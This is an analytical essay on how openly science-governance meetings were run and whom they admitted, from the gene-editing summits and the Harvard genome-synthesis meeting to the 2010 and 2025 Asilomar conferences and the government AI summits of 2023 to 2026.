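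The US National Academies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society held the International Summit on Human Gene Editing in Washington from 1 to 3 December 2015. Reporters could attend and publish freely, and the organisers broadcast the sessions online. Outsiders could therefore learn which scientist had argued for what without waiting for a statement, and could respond during the summit.

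The open format also let in people who were not on the programme, whereas the Geneva meeting had no audience. During one discussion, a mother in the audience described the death of her baby son from a severe birth defect six days after he was born, and urged the scientists to prevent such diseases if they could. Her plea shows that admitting the public need not lead to more caution.

*Behind Closed Doors* (2016), by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group sceptical of biotechnology, acknowledges that the summit drew wide coverage and had speakers from a range of disciplines. The group still criticised the summit as insufficiently inclusive. It had a point about how decisions were made, because a 12-member organising committee, made up mostly of scientists and including Berg and Baltimore, issued the closing statement without a vote by the audience.

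According to that statement, it would be irresponsible to make heritable changes in patients until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. This gave the public a larger role than the Asilomar statement had. But the committee did not say how to recognise such a consensus or who would look for it.

### Hong Kong, 2018: an announcement in front of the press

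Just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong in November 2018, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited the embryos of twin girls, who had already been born. He was due to speak there about embryo editing, but he had not mentioned any babies in the slides he sent the organisers in advance.

The organisers let He Jiankui speak, and on 28 November he presented his data to a packed hall, with a bank of photographers at the front and viewers around the world watching online. The moderator, the British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, warned the audience that he would stop the session if there was too much disruption. He Jiankui then answered questions from scientists and the press, and disclosed another pregnancy.

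Within hours, scientists outside Hong Kong began criticising He Jiankui's slides online, and pointed out that the edits did not match the natural mutation he had meant to copy. If the meeting had been closed, only the people present could have done that, and everyone else would have depended on his publicity videos or a statement from the organisers. The open session also made it much harder for anyone to play the matter down. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

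Openness did not prevent the experiment. Several foreign scientists had heard about his plans in confidence and had not made them public, and reporters broke the story. There was also a case against letting him speak, since a summit on responsible science was giving its most famous session to a man who had ignored its advice. On balance the organisers were probably right to let him speak, because the news was already out and his claims would otherwise have gone unexamined.

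The summit's organising committee condemned the work as irresponsible, but in the same statement it said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials of heritable editing. The 2015 committee had insisted on broad societal consensus first, and nobody had shown that such a consensus existed. Anyone could see the change by comparing the two statements, but people watching online had no more say in the wording than newspaper readers had in 1975.

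### London, 2023: patients on the stage

Patients spoke at the third summit, at the Francis Crick Institute in London in March 2023. The best known was Victoria Gray, from Mississippi, the first person with sickle cell disease to receive gene-edited cells in an American trial. She described years of severe pain and her life since the treatment.

Gray knew things about the disease and the treatment that no researcher could have learned in a laboratory. She was one of the people directly exposed to a technology, a group that Asilomar had left out. But the organisers had chosen the patients, and somebody whose treatment has worked is likely to speak well of it. Her treatment also changed only her own blood-forming cells, so her experience had limited bearing on whether anyone should edit embryos.

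The organising committee stated that heritable editing remained unacceptable at that time, and called for treatments like Gray's to become affordable and available in poorer countries. The patients may have helped to make price and access prominent, though many scientists were already worried about both. Lay people still had no vote, but they have written their own conclusions in separate citizens' juries on genome editing.

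### Harvard, 2016: a journal's embargo

On 10 May 2016, five months after the open summit in Washington, a different set of organisers held a largely closed meeting at Harvard Medical School. More than 130 scientists, business people, lawyers and ethicists discussed synthesising a complete human genome, which means making all three billion letters of its DNA from chemicals and putting it into a cell. The hosts were the geneticists George Church and Jef Boeke, Andrew Hessel of the software company Autodesk, and the lawyer Nancy Kelley.

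In *HGP-write*, their summary of the day, the hosts say they had planned an open meeting, with media on site, a live video feed and discussion on social media (Boeke, Church and colleagues, 2016). They dropped these plans because a journal was still reviewing their paper about the project, and the journal's rules limited what they could discuss in public. According to an article in The Conversation by a synthetic biology researcher, the hosts learned of their paper's delay only days before the meeting, when dozens of guests were already on their way. The journal's editors had asked for more about the ethical, social and legal issues.

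The hosts gave a second reason for closing the meeting. Genetic Literacy Project's *Was Harvard meeting on synthesizing human genome too "secretive"?* quotes their message to the guests: "we intentionally did not invite the media", so that everyone could speak freely without fear of being misquoted. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to have reporters on site. The Conversation's article says the hosts wrote the message after the embargo had forced them to close the meeting, and so treats candour as a benefit of the closure rather than the original reason for it.

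But at least one participant thought the real reason to keep the press out was candour. In Science Friday's radio programme *A Synthetic Human Genome?* (2016), the Harvard scientist Jeffrey Way said that people would censor themselves in front of the press for fear of saying something stupid and reading it the next day. He wanted them to agree on a plan first and then present it to the public.

The hosts filmed the whole meeting and intended to release the video once the journal had published the article, which weakens Way's argument. The delay gave guests some protection from next-day headlines, but those who knew of the plan had little reason to think that a foolish remark would stay private.

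### Endy and Zoloth's objection

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, turned down his invitation. On 9 May he posted part of it on Twitter and commented that anyone who needed secrecy to discuss this research was "doing something wrong", as Boston Magazine's *Harvard Held a Closed Meeting on Genome Synthesis* (2016) reports. The next day he and Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at Northwestern University, published an essay against the meeting.

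Endy and Zoloth (2016) argued in *Should We Synthesize a Human Genome?* that people should discuss whether to make a human genome before discussing how. They wrote that most of the first participants had "a significant material interest in proceeding". They wanted theologians, philosophers and ethicists from various traditions, and civil society groups that had long been sceptical of the field, to take part from the beginning. They also doubted the science, and suggested synthesising less controversial and more useful genomes first.

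Their point about money was fair. The article then under review, Boeke and colleagues' *The Genome Project–Write* (2016), lists Church's financial ties to four companies directly related to its subject and acknowledges Autodesk's sponsorship of the meetings. Endy had a financial interest too, since he and Church had helped found the DNA synthesis company Gen9, but he was arguing against a project that might have brought Gen9 business.

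The critics had a weaker case about ethics. Zoloth said on the radio that bioethicists and theologians had never before been excluded to this extent. The programme in HGP-write's *May 2016 Meeting* (2016) includes an 80-minute lunchtime discussion of whether the project was "a wise choice" and another hour on regulation and bioethics. Several specialists in ethics and law spoke in these sessions. The hosts had therefore made time to discuss whether to pursue the project, though they gave most of the day to how to do it. The programme does not list a theologian or anyone from a critical campaign group, so that part of the complaint stands.

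Zoloth accepted that some meetings should be private but objected to one that was "secret in addition to being private", as she told The New York Times for *Scientists Hold Secret Meeting to Consider Creating a Synthetic Human Genome*. By this standard the Geneva meeting was private but not secret, because the WHO announced it, named the participants and answered questions at the end. The Harvard hosts told guests not to contact the media or tweet during the meeting, and many people first heard of it from its critics.

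### What the embargo required, and what it cost

The hosts had at least two less drastic choices. They could have postponed the meeting, which would have been expensive and annoying because guests were already travelling. They could also have invited reporters under an embargo until the article came out, much as Berg had done for a shorter period in 1975. *Science* published the article on 2 June, so the reporters would have had to wait 23 days.

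The hosts may even have admitted a few reporters under embargo. Rob Carlson, a biotechnology investor who was invited but could not go, wrote in a blog post, *Late Night, Unedited Musings on Synthesizing Secret Genomes*, that several reporters had attended and were respecting the embargo. He would not say how he knew. The Conversation's article confirms that one person from the media attended, Simone Ross, a co-founder of Techonomy Media. If Carlson was right, the hosts got no credit for admitting reporters because nobody outside the meeting knew.

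Carlson compared scientists' private talk to the "pillow talk" that couples need to be honest with each other. The comparison is vivid but fits a meeting of 130 people poorly. Neither he nor Way was a neutral judge, because both were among the embargoed article's 25 authors.

The lawyer Hank Greely, who had taken part in the Napa meeting, accepted private meetings on sensitive subjects, but only for "very early, and usually small, discussions". The Harvard organisers had already held such a discussion, with 26 people in New York in October 2015, and Greely doubted that it made sense to close a second meeting five times as large.

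The press reaction was fierce. *The New York Times* put "Secret Meeting" in its headline, but later changed it to say that scientists had talked "privately". Other outlets used pictures from *Blade Runner*, and a blogger compared the guests to Bond villains. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society called the meeting "a new low in scientific accountability". Some coverage implied that scientists were planning to manufacture people, although the proposal was to work with cells in a dish.

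The embargo then made it harder for the hosts to correct the record, because they still could not discuss the article. They declined to comment in detail to The Conversation and turned down an invitation from the radio programme. Church did give interviews, and told the Washington Post, in a story reprinted by Jewish World Review, that "there was nothing secret or private about it", but that in hindsight they should not have tied the meeting to a peer-reviewed paper. Tom Ellis, a guest and synthetic biologist from Imperial College London, told *Nature* that there was "a lot of confusion on the day", because some people knew about the review and others were trying to find out, according to Scientific American's *Plan to Synthesize Human Genome Triggers a Mixed Response*.

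As they had promised, the hosts posted videos, photographs, the programme and a 13-page summary, so outsiders can now check most of what the critics and defenders said. The summary says that participants disagreed about both the usefulness and the ethics of the project, and that scientists can earn the public's trust only through a long process of "transparency, engagement, and addressing concerns". By the time outsiders could read the summary, *Science* had already published the proposal, which aimed to raise $100 million that year. Endy and Zoloth said in June that they were still waiting for a serious public debate.

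The organisers' next meeting, in New York in May 2017, was more open. More than 250 people from ten countries attended, including artists, citizen scientists and lay people, according to GP-write (2017), as the project now called itself. The organisers streamed the first session live and later posted the rest, and reporters came for a briefing and a laboratory tour. The organisers had also dropped "Human" from the project's name and widened its scope, largely in response to comments from the press and other scientists. By their own account, though, the meeting was about the concrete steps the project could take and how to communicate its risks and benefits. The questions they listed did not include whether to go ahead at all, which Endy and Zoloth had wanted the public to discuss first.

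## Two later conferences on the Asilomar model, 2010 and 2025

The genome project's hosts opened their meetings only after critics had attacked them. The organisers of two later conferences at Asilomar knew what critics had said about the 1975 meeting, so they invited a wider range of people from the start. The first, in March 2010, dealt with geoengineering, or large-scale intervention in the climate to counteract global warming. The second, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", marked the original conference's fiftieth anniversary in 2025.

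| | March 2010 | February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Rules for geoengineering research | The future of biotechnology |
| Attendance | More than 175, from 15 countries | About 300, from 25 countries |
| Reporters | Admitted, but no stories until the end | Admitted, and asked to hold their stories until the end |
| Final text | One statement, in the organisers' name only | 27 documents, each endorsed by at least 10% of attendees |

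### Who came in 2010

Some geoengineers want to reflect a little sunlight back into space, for example with sulphur particles high in the atmosphere, and others want to take carbon dioxide out of the air. By 2010 a few scientists hoped to test such ideas outdoors, and that year's conference was supposed to work out guidelines for the tests. Paul Berg was its honorary chair. According to a *Wired* article quoted in Big Think's *Climate Response*, every participant received the *Rolling Stone* report on the 1975 meeting.

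People needed an invitation to attend, but they could apply for one. Almost four months before the conference, the chair of the organising committee told an online geoengineering group how to do so (MacCracken, 2009, *Asilomar Conference on Climate Intervention Technologies*). There was no fee, but guests could expect to pay $600 to $800 for food and lodging.

A non-profit called the Climate Response Fund sponsored the conference. In *The Asilomar International Conference on Climate Intervention Technologies* (2011), the fund's head, Leinen, lists historians, philosophers, economists, treaty lawyers, business people and environmental groups among the guests, and says the committee also invited people who had spoken against geoengineering. According to UCAR's *Getting serious about geoengineering* (2010), the physical sciences, social sciences, ethics, law, economics and several other fields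 had roughly equal numbers of participants. If so, natural scientists were in the minority, unlike in 1975. Neither list mentions anyone who came simply as a member of the public.

### A press embargo for the age of blogs

Leinen told KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, for *Geoengineering* (2010) that people suspected "a conference of the technologists getting together in a closed room" to write their own rules. She said this was wrong. Reporters, authors and documentary makers could attend the whole conference.

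They had to accept an embargo that also covered blogs and online chat, and follow what MacCracken called the Chatham House Rule. His version was stricter than the real one and forbade quoting any participant without permission. He wanted the discussion to be "open and exploratory". KQED's *Concerns Abound as Geoengineering Conference Opens* (2010) called the restrictions "almost unheard of in the Internet age" and printed the organisers' reasons. The organisers said that reports written before participants had heard every point of view would be incomplete and might mislead, and that the embargo would make online arguments less likely to break out before the participants were ready to join in.

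The first reason would justify an embargo on almost any event longer than a day. The second is more candid, but it amounts to excluding outsiders from the debate until the insiders have finished.

### The sponsor, and the people who stayed away

Just before the conference, the blogger Joe Romm publicised the Climate Response Fund's ties to Climos, a geoengineering company in San Francisco. Ken Caldeira, a leading climate scientist at the Carnegie Institution, gave the possible conflict of interest as one reason for not going. In an email to colleagues, *Joe Romm post and comment on attending the Asilomar meeting*, Caldeira (2010) said that the meeting was expected to help legitimise the fund and raise money for it, and that he had seen no commitment from the fund not to pay for field tests.

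On 22 March, the day the conference opened, the fund's board promised never to pay for field experiments, which reportedly reassured some scientists and journalists. The promise covered only the fund's own spending, and a company that hoped to sell geoengineering could still gain from a respectable set of rules.

Campaigners had a more basic objection. More than 70 groups signed an open letter against the conference. ETC Group's *SIGN ON! Open Letter Opposing Asilomar Geoengineering Conference* argued that the priority was to decide whether "the community of nations and peoples" found geoengineering acceptable at all, before anyone discussed the conditions for experiments. Endy and Zoloth made much the same complaint about the Harvard genome meeting six years later. Diana Bronson of ETC Group called Asilomar "the wrong conversation, with the wrong people, at the wrong time", and wanted the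 discussion to take place in a forum like the United Nations, where the people most affected by climate change could be heard.

Adding more seats would not have satisfied her. But other environmental groups did attend, most of them to take part rather than to protest, according to *New Scientist*. Burns (2010), the editor of an environmental law journal, circulated that magazine's coverage along with a report from *The Economist*.

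### A statement the participants would not adopt

On the last morning, participants queued at a microphone for more than an hour to object to a draft news release. The committee came back an hour later with a rewritten version, but some people still objected, so the committee issued the text in its own name rather than the conference's.

A year later, Leinen described this text as a "consensus statement on behalf of the participants", but KQED's account, written on the day, makes that hard to accept. Still, the text probably had a good deal of support, since the organisers reported in Climate Response Fund's *Unprecedented International Conference Focuses on Social and Ecological Ramifications of Climate Intervention* that many participants wanted to add their signatures. Consensus was harder to reach than it had been for Berg, who won approval for his statement from a much more uniform group,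 because the 2010 committee had invited people who disagreed with one another.

The statement said that more research was "indispensable" and that further discussions "must involve government and civil society". Physics Today's *Asilomar meeting asks, what rules for geoengineering?* (2010) reports that the statement called for governments and the public to decide together which schemes were acceptable.

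The guests disagreed most about small field tests. One group hoped to brighten clouds over 10,000 square kilometres of ocean by spraying sea salt from ten ships, a test too small to cool the climate noticeably. Many of the climate scientists thought existing rules for ocean experiments were probably enough. The social scientists and policy experts disagreed, and warned of a public backlash if researchers went ahead without consulting anybody. Berg's meeting had almost nobody to make that argument, so the wider guest list changed the discussion here.

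It is harder to show that it changed the conclusions. The last of the five principles in the committee's final report, published that November, says that public participation in planning and overseeing research "must be provided", but not who must provide it. The committee had started from principles drawn up at Oxford, which already called for public participation and which one of their proponents had presented to the British Parliament before the conference. The participants generally endorsed the Oxford principles. KQED's *Geoengineering Report* (2010) notes that most of the committee's five principles concerned transparency, a recurring theme of the conference, although the conference had forbidden daily reporting.

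Outside the conference, ETC Group won more from governments than the conference's guests did. In October 2010 the 193 members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a resolution that the group had proposed and lobbied for. It said that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and its risks had been considered, with an exception for small controlled studies. The Wilson Center's *Geoengineering for Decision Makers* calls this a de facto moratorium, but points out that countries had not treated such decisions as legally binding and that the United States was not a member.

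The broader discussion may have had a slower effect. Schäfer and Low (2014), in *Asilomar moments*, compared the debates about recombinant DNA and geoengineering and concluded that even a test with a negligible physical effect needs extra oversight, because it raises concerns beyond the experiment itself. RIFS (2017), a research institute in Potsdam, observed that the debate on genetic engineering had also begun with social and ethical questions but later narrowed, while in geoengineering the wider concerns had so far remained central. The conference was only one of many influences on that debate, including reports by scientific academies and hearings in two parliaments.

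### The guests of 2025

Around 2000, when scientists were planning a 25th-anniversary meeting, Davatelis proposed in *A DNA Summit* a conference that would include "the lay public". Davatelis was disappointed that the meeting was instead planned as an invitation-only gathering of the original participants, historians and other guests. Russo had reported those plans in the same magazine, in *Another Asilomar?*

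The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting went further, though not as far as Davatelis wanted. Among the organisers were Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, and Drew Endy, who had turned down the Harvard meeting in 2016. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, describes a deliberate effort to bring in women, social scientists, policymakers and people from China and the global South. Campaigners for and against genetically modified crops, members of Indigenous groups and a ballet company also attended. About a fifth of the guests were early-career "Next Generation Leaders", whom the organisers selected separately.

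One of these was Naomi Kosmehl of Save Our Seeds, a campaign group. Kosmehl (2025) writes in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* that most participants worked in biotechnology, and that most had trained and were based in the United States. Neither she nor Cobb counted the non-scientists. She adds that the guests from the global South had no part in organising the working groups. A participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter felt privileged to be "among the few Africans" there.

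Only registered people could attend the sessions. Shortly before the meeting, Stevens and Newman, two critics of the biotechnology industry, described the arrangements for everyone else in *Asilomar déjà vu?* (2025). Visitors could look at historical displays in the chapel, and small groups could stand outside the workshop rooms while Next Generation Leaders told them about the issues. The organisers had reportedly invited some critics but refused at least one, an unnamed practising scientist. Stevens and Newman, who reported the refusal, did not know the reason for it.

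Reporters had to register as journalists. The organisers encouraged them to publish nothing until the summit ended, a gentler restriction than in 1975 or 2010, but participants could declare any working discussion off the record. *Science*, *Nature*, *The Economist*, *The New York Times* and *The New Yorker* all had someone there. The format probably limited reporters more than the rules did. So many sessions ran at once that Cobb thought no one person could capture it all, whereas in 1975 a reporter could hear most of the argument from one hall.

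### Twenty-seven entreaties

The organisers divided the programme into five themes: pathogens and biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and public involvement in biotechnology. The participants soon realised they could not agree on a position even for each theme. They produced nearly 30 separate texts and spent about three months revising and endorsing them online.

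The organisers published any text endorsed by at least 10% of attendees, or about 30 people. They called these texts "entreaties" so that people could sign without agreeing with every word. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's 90% rule had let a small minority block a principle in 2017. Historian Charles Weiner had advised such meetings to make dissent visible, and a 10% threshold does that well, but it also allows an entreaty to be published when 270 of the 300 attendees have not endorsed it.

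Some entreaties contain detailed technical proposals. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the one on AI suggests levels of access to data, modelled on laboratory safety levels. The working group on data had discussed Evo 2, an AI model that designs genetic sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect people out of the training data, but within a month of publication a user put that data back and shared the altered model.

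Other entreaties would probably not exist without the wider guest list. The clearest example is a video made by people in the Indigenous biotechnology sessions. *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025) includes it with the other entreaties. Some of the younger researchers wanted community laboratories and other alternatives to ordinary companies. Cobb noticed, however, that the detailed entreaties were implicitly aimed at funders, governments and leading scientists, while the more radical ones were mainly addressed to people who already agreed with them. The new guests therefore added conclusions of their own but did not much change those of the experts.

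*Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a post on the blog Making Science Public, makes a harsher comparison. The scientists of 1975 promised to restrain themselves, and the NIH could turn their promise into rules, whereas an entreaty only asks others to act and commits its signers to nothing. This is a weakness, but the contrast is overstated. A regulator can adopt a good proposal whether or not its signers promised to obey it, and the 1975 promise mattered largely because the NIH paid for much of the research. Regulators may have more trouble with the number of entreaties, since there are 27, they vary in detail, and some conflict. In August 2026 the scientists Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published an analysis that sorted them into six groups and tried to reconcile them.

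The day after the summit, the Hoover Institution brought together 50 scholars, government representatives and industry leaders to discuss largely the same themes. This group was closer to the usual make-up of an expert meeting, and perhaps more likely to influence policy.

### Participants' and critics' verdicts

Cobb, who took part in the discussions on biological warfare, enjoyed the summit. He thought it "inevitably fell short" of its ambitions, but this did not trouble him because the entreaties were meant as starting points. A young scientist writing for NC State University felt lucky to have been chosen and welcomed the attempt to correct the exclusions of 1975.

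Kosmehl had expected scientists to talk about the risks of their own work, and was dismayed that they worried mostly about the public's lack of trust in biotechnology. Some working groups ended up discussing how to lobby ministers with success stories. One group began to design safety levels for releasing engineered organisms, then on the last day proposed dropping the word "safety" from the name because the scheme should reflect benefits too. Kosmehl campaigns against the industry, and the younger researchers Cobb describes sound more willing to argue about power and fairness than the scientists in her account. But her example of the safety levels is specific, and it shows how a mixed group can still adopt the developers' framing.

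While the conference was still running, GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) publicised an open statement in which civil society groups disputed the democratic legitimacy of any conclusions the meeting might reach.

A month before the summit, Hurlbut had given a reason why a better guest list might not be enough. He argued that people remember the scientists of 1975 as having steered between the technology's risks and the dangers of public reaction and overregulation. In that story, scientists decide which questions count and treat the public's view as a hazard to manage. Hurlbut thought this kind of self-regulation could win public acquiescence for a while but had ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

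It would be hard to prove that Asilomar caused the distrust, because people have had many other reasons to be wary of biotechnology companies. His point about the questions is easier to check. Stevens and Newman complained that human genetic engineering was missing from the 2025 agenda, as it had been in 1975. The organisers did highlight research that makes viruses more dangerous, and they admitted critics of gene drives. But according to Cobb, the participants hardly discussed either subject, so putting a question on the agenda does not guarantee a discussion, even with the right people in the room.

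### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms made from the opposite forms. Some researchers fear that these bacteria could evade the immune systems of people and other species, because those systems evolved to recognise ordinary molecules.

Scientists themselves warned about this. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, belonged to a group that called for a moratorium shortly before the 2025 summit, according to WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*. Cobb mentions a published declaration in which dozens of leading researchers warned of devastating microbes that people would have no defence against.

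Specialists had therefore already taken a position before the summit began. Its advance materials said that participants might recommend against building mirror life, but they also proposed a list of open questions and of who should help answer them. Stevens and Newman objected that the materials focused more on how the research might proceed than on whether to stop it. They added that some critics wondered why an organism nobody could yet make was getting so much attention when existing work on dangerous viruses was getting so little. At the summit, participants debated whether to ban the research or regulate it, and who should decide. At least one entreaty rejected the idea that mirror life was inevitable. Kosmehl had the impression that the real discussion had taken place before the conference.

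An international conference on the risks of mirror life, which Campos attended, followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. By then the researchers had made the most cautious proposal on the subject, without prompting from the campaigners and artists at Asilomar. But nobody can build a mirror bacterium with current methods, so these scientists would give up much less under a moratorium than Berg's colleagues did in 1974, when they put off experiments they already knew how to do.

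## Government AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Scientists, charities and academies organised most of the meetings described so far. Since November 2023, governments have held four international AI summits, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Attendance grew from about 150 people to several hundred thousand, while safety went from being the whole purpose of the series to one topic among many. This seems to support a common argument for short guest lists, that wider attendance dilutes a safety agenda.

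| Summit | Attendance | Who endorsed the main text | Main result on safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 150 people | 28 countries and the EU | A joint warning about the most advanced AI, and a plan to give governments early access to new models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Partly online | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers) | Safety promises from 16 companies |
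| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 people | About 60 countries | No substantial commitment |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 250,000 to 500,000 visitors | About 90 countries and organisations | A non-binding vision of trusted AI |

### Bletchley Park, 2023

The British government limited the first summit mainly to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and a few specialised systems that might be as dangerous. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, announced that only 100 people would be invited because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*.

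The UK government's official list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 120 bodies besides the British government itself. They include 27 other governments, 46 universities, research institutes and civil society groups, 40 companies and related organisations, and seven international bodies. The consultancy Forrester, in *The UK AI Safety Summit*, put the number of people at around 150. Several of the groups, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, were well known for criticising AI companies. The list also includes techUK, which represents technology firms, but no trade union.

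Reporters saw very little of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. *AI Safety Summit takeaways* (2023), from the British technology news site UKTN, describes journalists from all over the world confined to a media centre in a different building while most of the talks were held behind closed doors. They got a few short interviews and some off-the-record question sessions. One prominent journalist compared the arrangements to an event run by the Chinese state.

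The press could not attend the roundtable discussions that took up much of the first day. Clifford said afterwards that people with a range of opinions had taken part and had asked the companies some "tough questions", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. The organisers went over the main points of each roundtable with the chairs and published them the same day in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Outsiders could therefore read roughly what the participants had discussed, but they could not learn what the tough questions were or how the companies answered them. Reporters at Bletchley Park could publish at once, but they had much less to report than those at Asilomar in 1975, who heard nearly everything and had to wait to publish.

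Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models might cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that AI companies would give governments early access to their systems, though there were few details.

### The open letter of October 2023

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including trade union bodies and leading human rights organisations, sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories complained that the government had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", let large technology companies dominate a closed event, and concentrated on speculative risks at the expense of harms that AI was already causing. Connected by Data, a campaign group that also ran the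 People's Panel on AI, a citizens' panel held alongside the summit, announced the letter in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023).

The attendance list supports the complaint about workers, since it includes no unions. The charge that companies dominated is harder to judge. Companies and related organisations made up a third of the 120 bodies, fewer than the universities, institutes and civil society groups. But the companies built the systems under discussion and knew the most about them, so they may have had influence out of proportion to their number.

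The government gave several reasons for keeping the meeting small. Clifford's point about the venue is true but weak, because the government chose the venue. A better reason, given in the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), is that the organisers wanted people "who have already done thinking in this area" to begin the conversation, and would continue it later. This resembles Paul Berg's 1975 rule of inviting people for their expertise or involvement, and has the same drawback. A union that had thought hard about AI and jobs, but not about frontier models, would not qualify.

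The organisers also said that outsiders had other ways to contribute. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement*, they acknowledged that places were limited and said they had welcomed outside views on the broadest possible impacts of AI. People who wrote in could try to influence the hosts, but they could not respond to a company executive in person. None of these reasons explains why the reporters in the media centre could not have watched the roundtables on a screen. Ministers may well have spoken more freely without reporters watching, especially with China taking part, but the government did not make that argument in its published case for a small meeting.

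### Seoul, 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a partly online "mini summit" that ran alongside a second conference in the same place with mostly the same participants. Governments, large AI companies, universities and civil society groups again took part. The leaders met by video link, and outsiders learned what they had agreed mainly from the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), which ten countries and the EU adopted. Another 2024 statement, by ministers, was supported by 27 countries and the EU, according to KEI's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*.

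The hosts had added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, as the declaration's title suggests, but the Seoul summit still produced the most specific safety promises of the series. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under these, leading developers that had not yet published frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models would do so before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* adds that the countries aimed to develop proposals on severe risks for discussion in France.

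### Paris, 2025

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, on a personal website, reports more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Four days of scientific and cultural activities preceded the summit, which also had many side events. Reporters and viewers at home could watch the main speeches live, a big change from Bletchley Park, but officials still negotiated the final statement in private.

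The loudest complaint about the Paris summit was the opposite of the one in 2023. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, who wrote that, given the science, world leaders should take the major risks far more seriously, and that the summit had missed the chance. According to Euronews (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also spoke of a "missed opportunity", the phrase the unions had used about Bletchley Park. He wanted the next summit to concentrate on keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI, and the economic changes it would bring, so his complaint was partly about competition with other countries as well as safety.

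RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from a British defence and security think tank, gives the most specific evidence. The organisers of the Paris summit sidelined the roughly 100 scientists behind the International AI Safety Report, which summarised what researchers knew about the risks. They also scheduled no follow-up with the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. That was a loss, because a public session on those frameworks would have let reporters ask which companies had kept their promise.

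CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that some side events at the Paris summit still dealt with frontier AI and the danger of losing human control of it. But many civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after the British summit were extremely disappointed with the final declaration, and the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign it. About 60 countries signed, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government refused partly because it thought the declaration gave too little attention to national security.

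Others preferred the broader meeting. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, told Axios that the right conversations were happening "because the right people are here". Müller and Spielkamp, two directors of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that attended, were pleased that the environmental impact of AI had reached international politics, and predicted in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that the subject was there to stay. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, went further and welcomed the chance to marginalise talk of existential risk for good. Bengio roughly agreed with him about what had happened to the agenda, but was alarmed by it.

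### New Delhi, 2026

India's AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the first in the series in a developing country and by far the largest. Deccan Herald's *Big tech giants in attendance, India sets course for AI* reports more than 500,000 visitors, while India Today NE's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* gives more than 250,000. Visitors could hear speeches and see what companies were showing, but few can have been near the negotiations, so they were observers at most.

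Participants came from more than 100 countries and included the leaders of India, Brazil, France and Spain, and the chief executives of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. One attendee found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", because the dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. China still endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did the United States. Reports of the number of endorsers range from just over 85 countries to 92 countries and organisations, probably because some added their names late.

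The New Delhi summit drew a milder form of the complaint made about Paris. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety to the spread of the technology and its use in economic development, but presents this as more a change of direction than a failure. *AI Impact Summit raises India's profile in global AI landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, is more critical. It points out that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" and left out "inclusivity", even though the summit was the best attended of the four. Thirteen AI developers also made voluntary commitments in New Delhi, under a title that used "Impact" instead of the "Safety" in the "Frontier AI Safety Commitments" signed in Seoul.

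The reaction may have been milder partly because Paris had already lowered expectations, and partly because people were worried about different dangers by then. Hubenko and Kapoor (2026), in *India kicks off AI Impact Summit amid rising safety concerns*, mention job security and child safety, which are closer to what the unions had wanted to discuss in 2023.

### Did wider attendance dilute the safety agenda?

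The wider range of attendees at later summits probably did not dilute the agenda by pushing safety aside, because the hosts chose each summit's subject before the guests arrived. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, while France chose "Action" and India chose "Impact". The French and Indian governments may have picked broader subjects partly to attract more countries, but they also had many other reasons.

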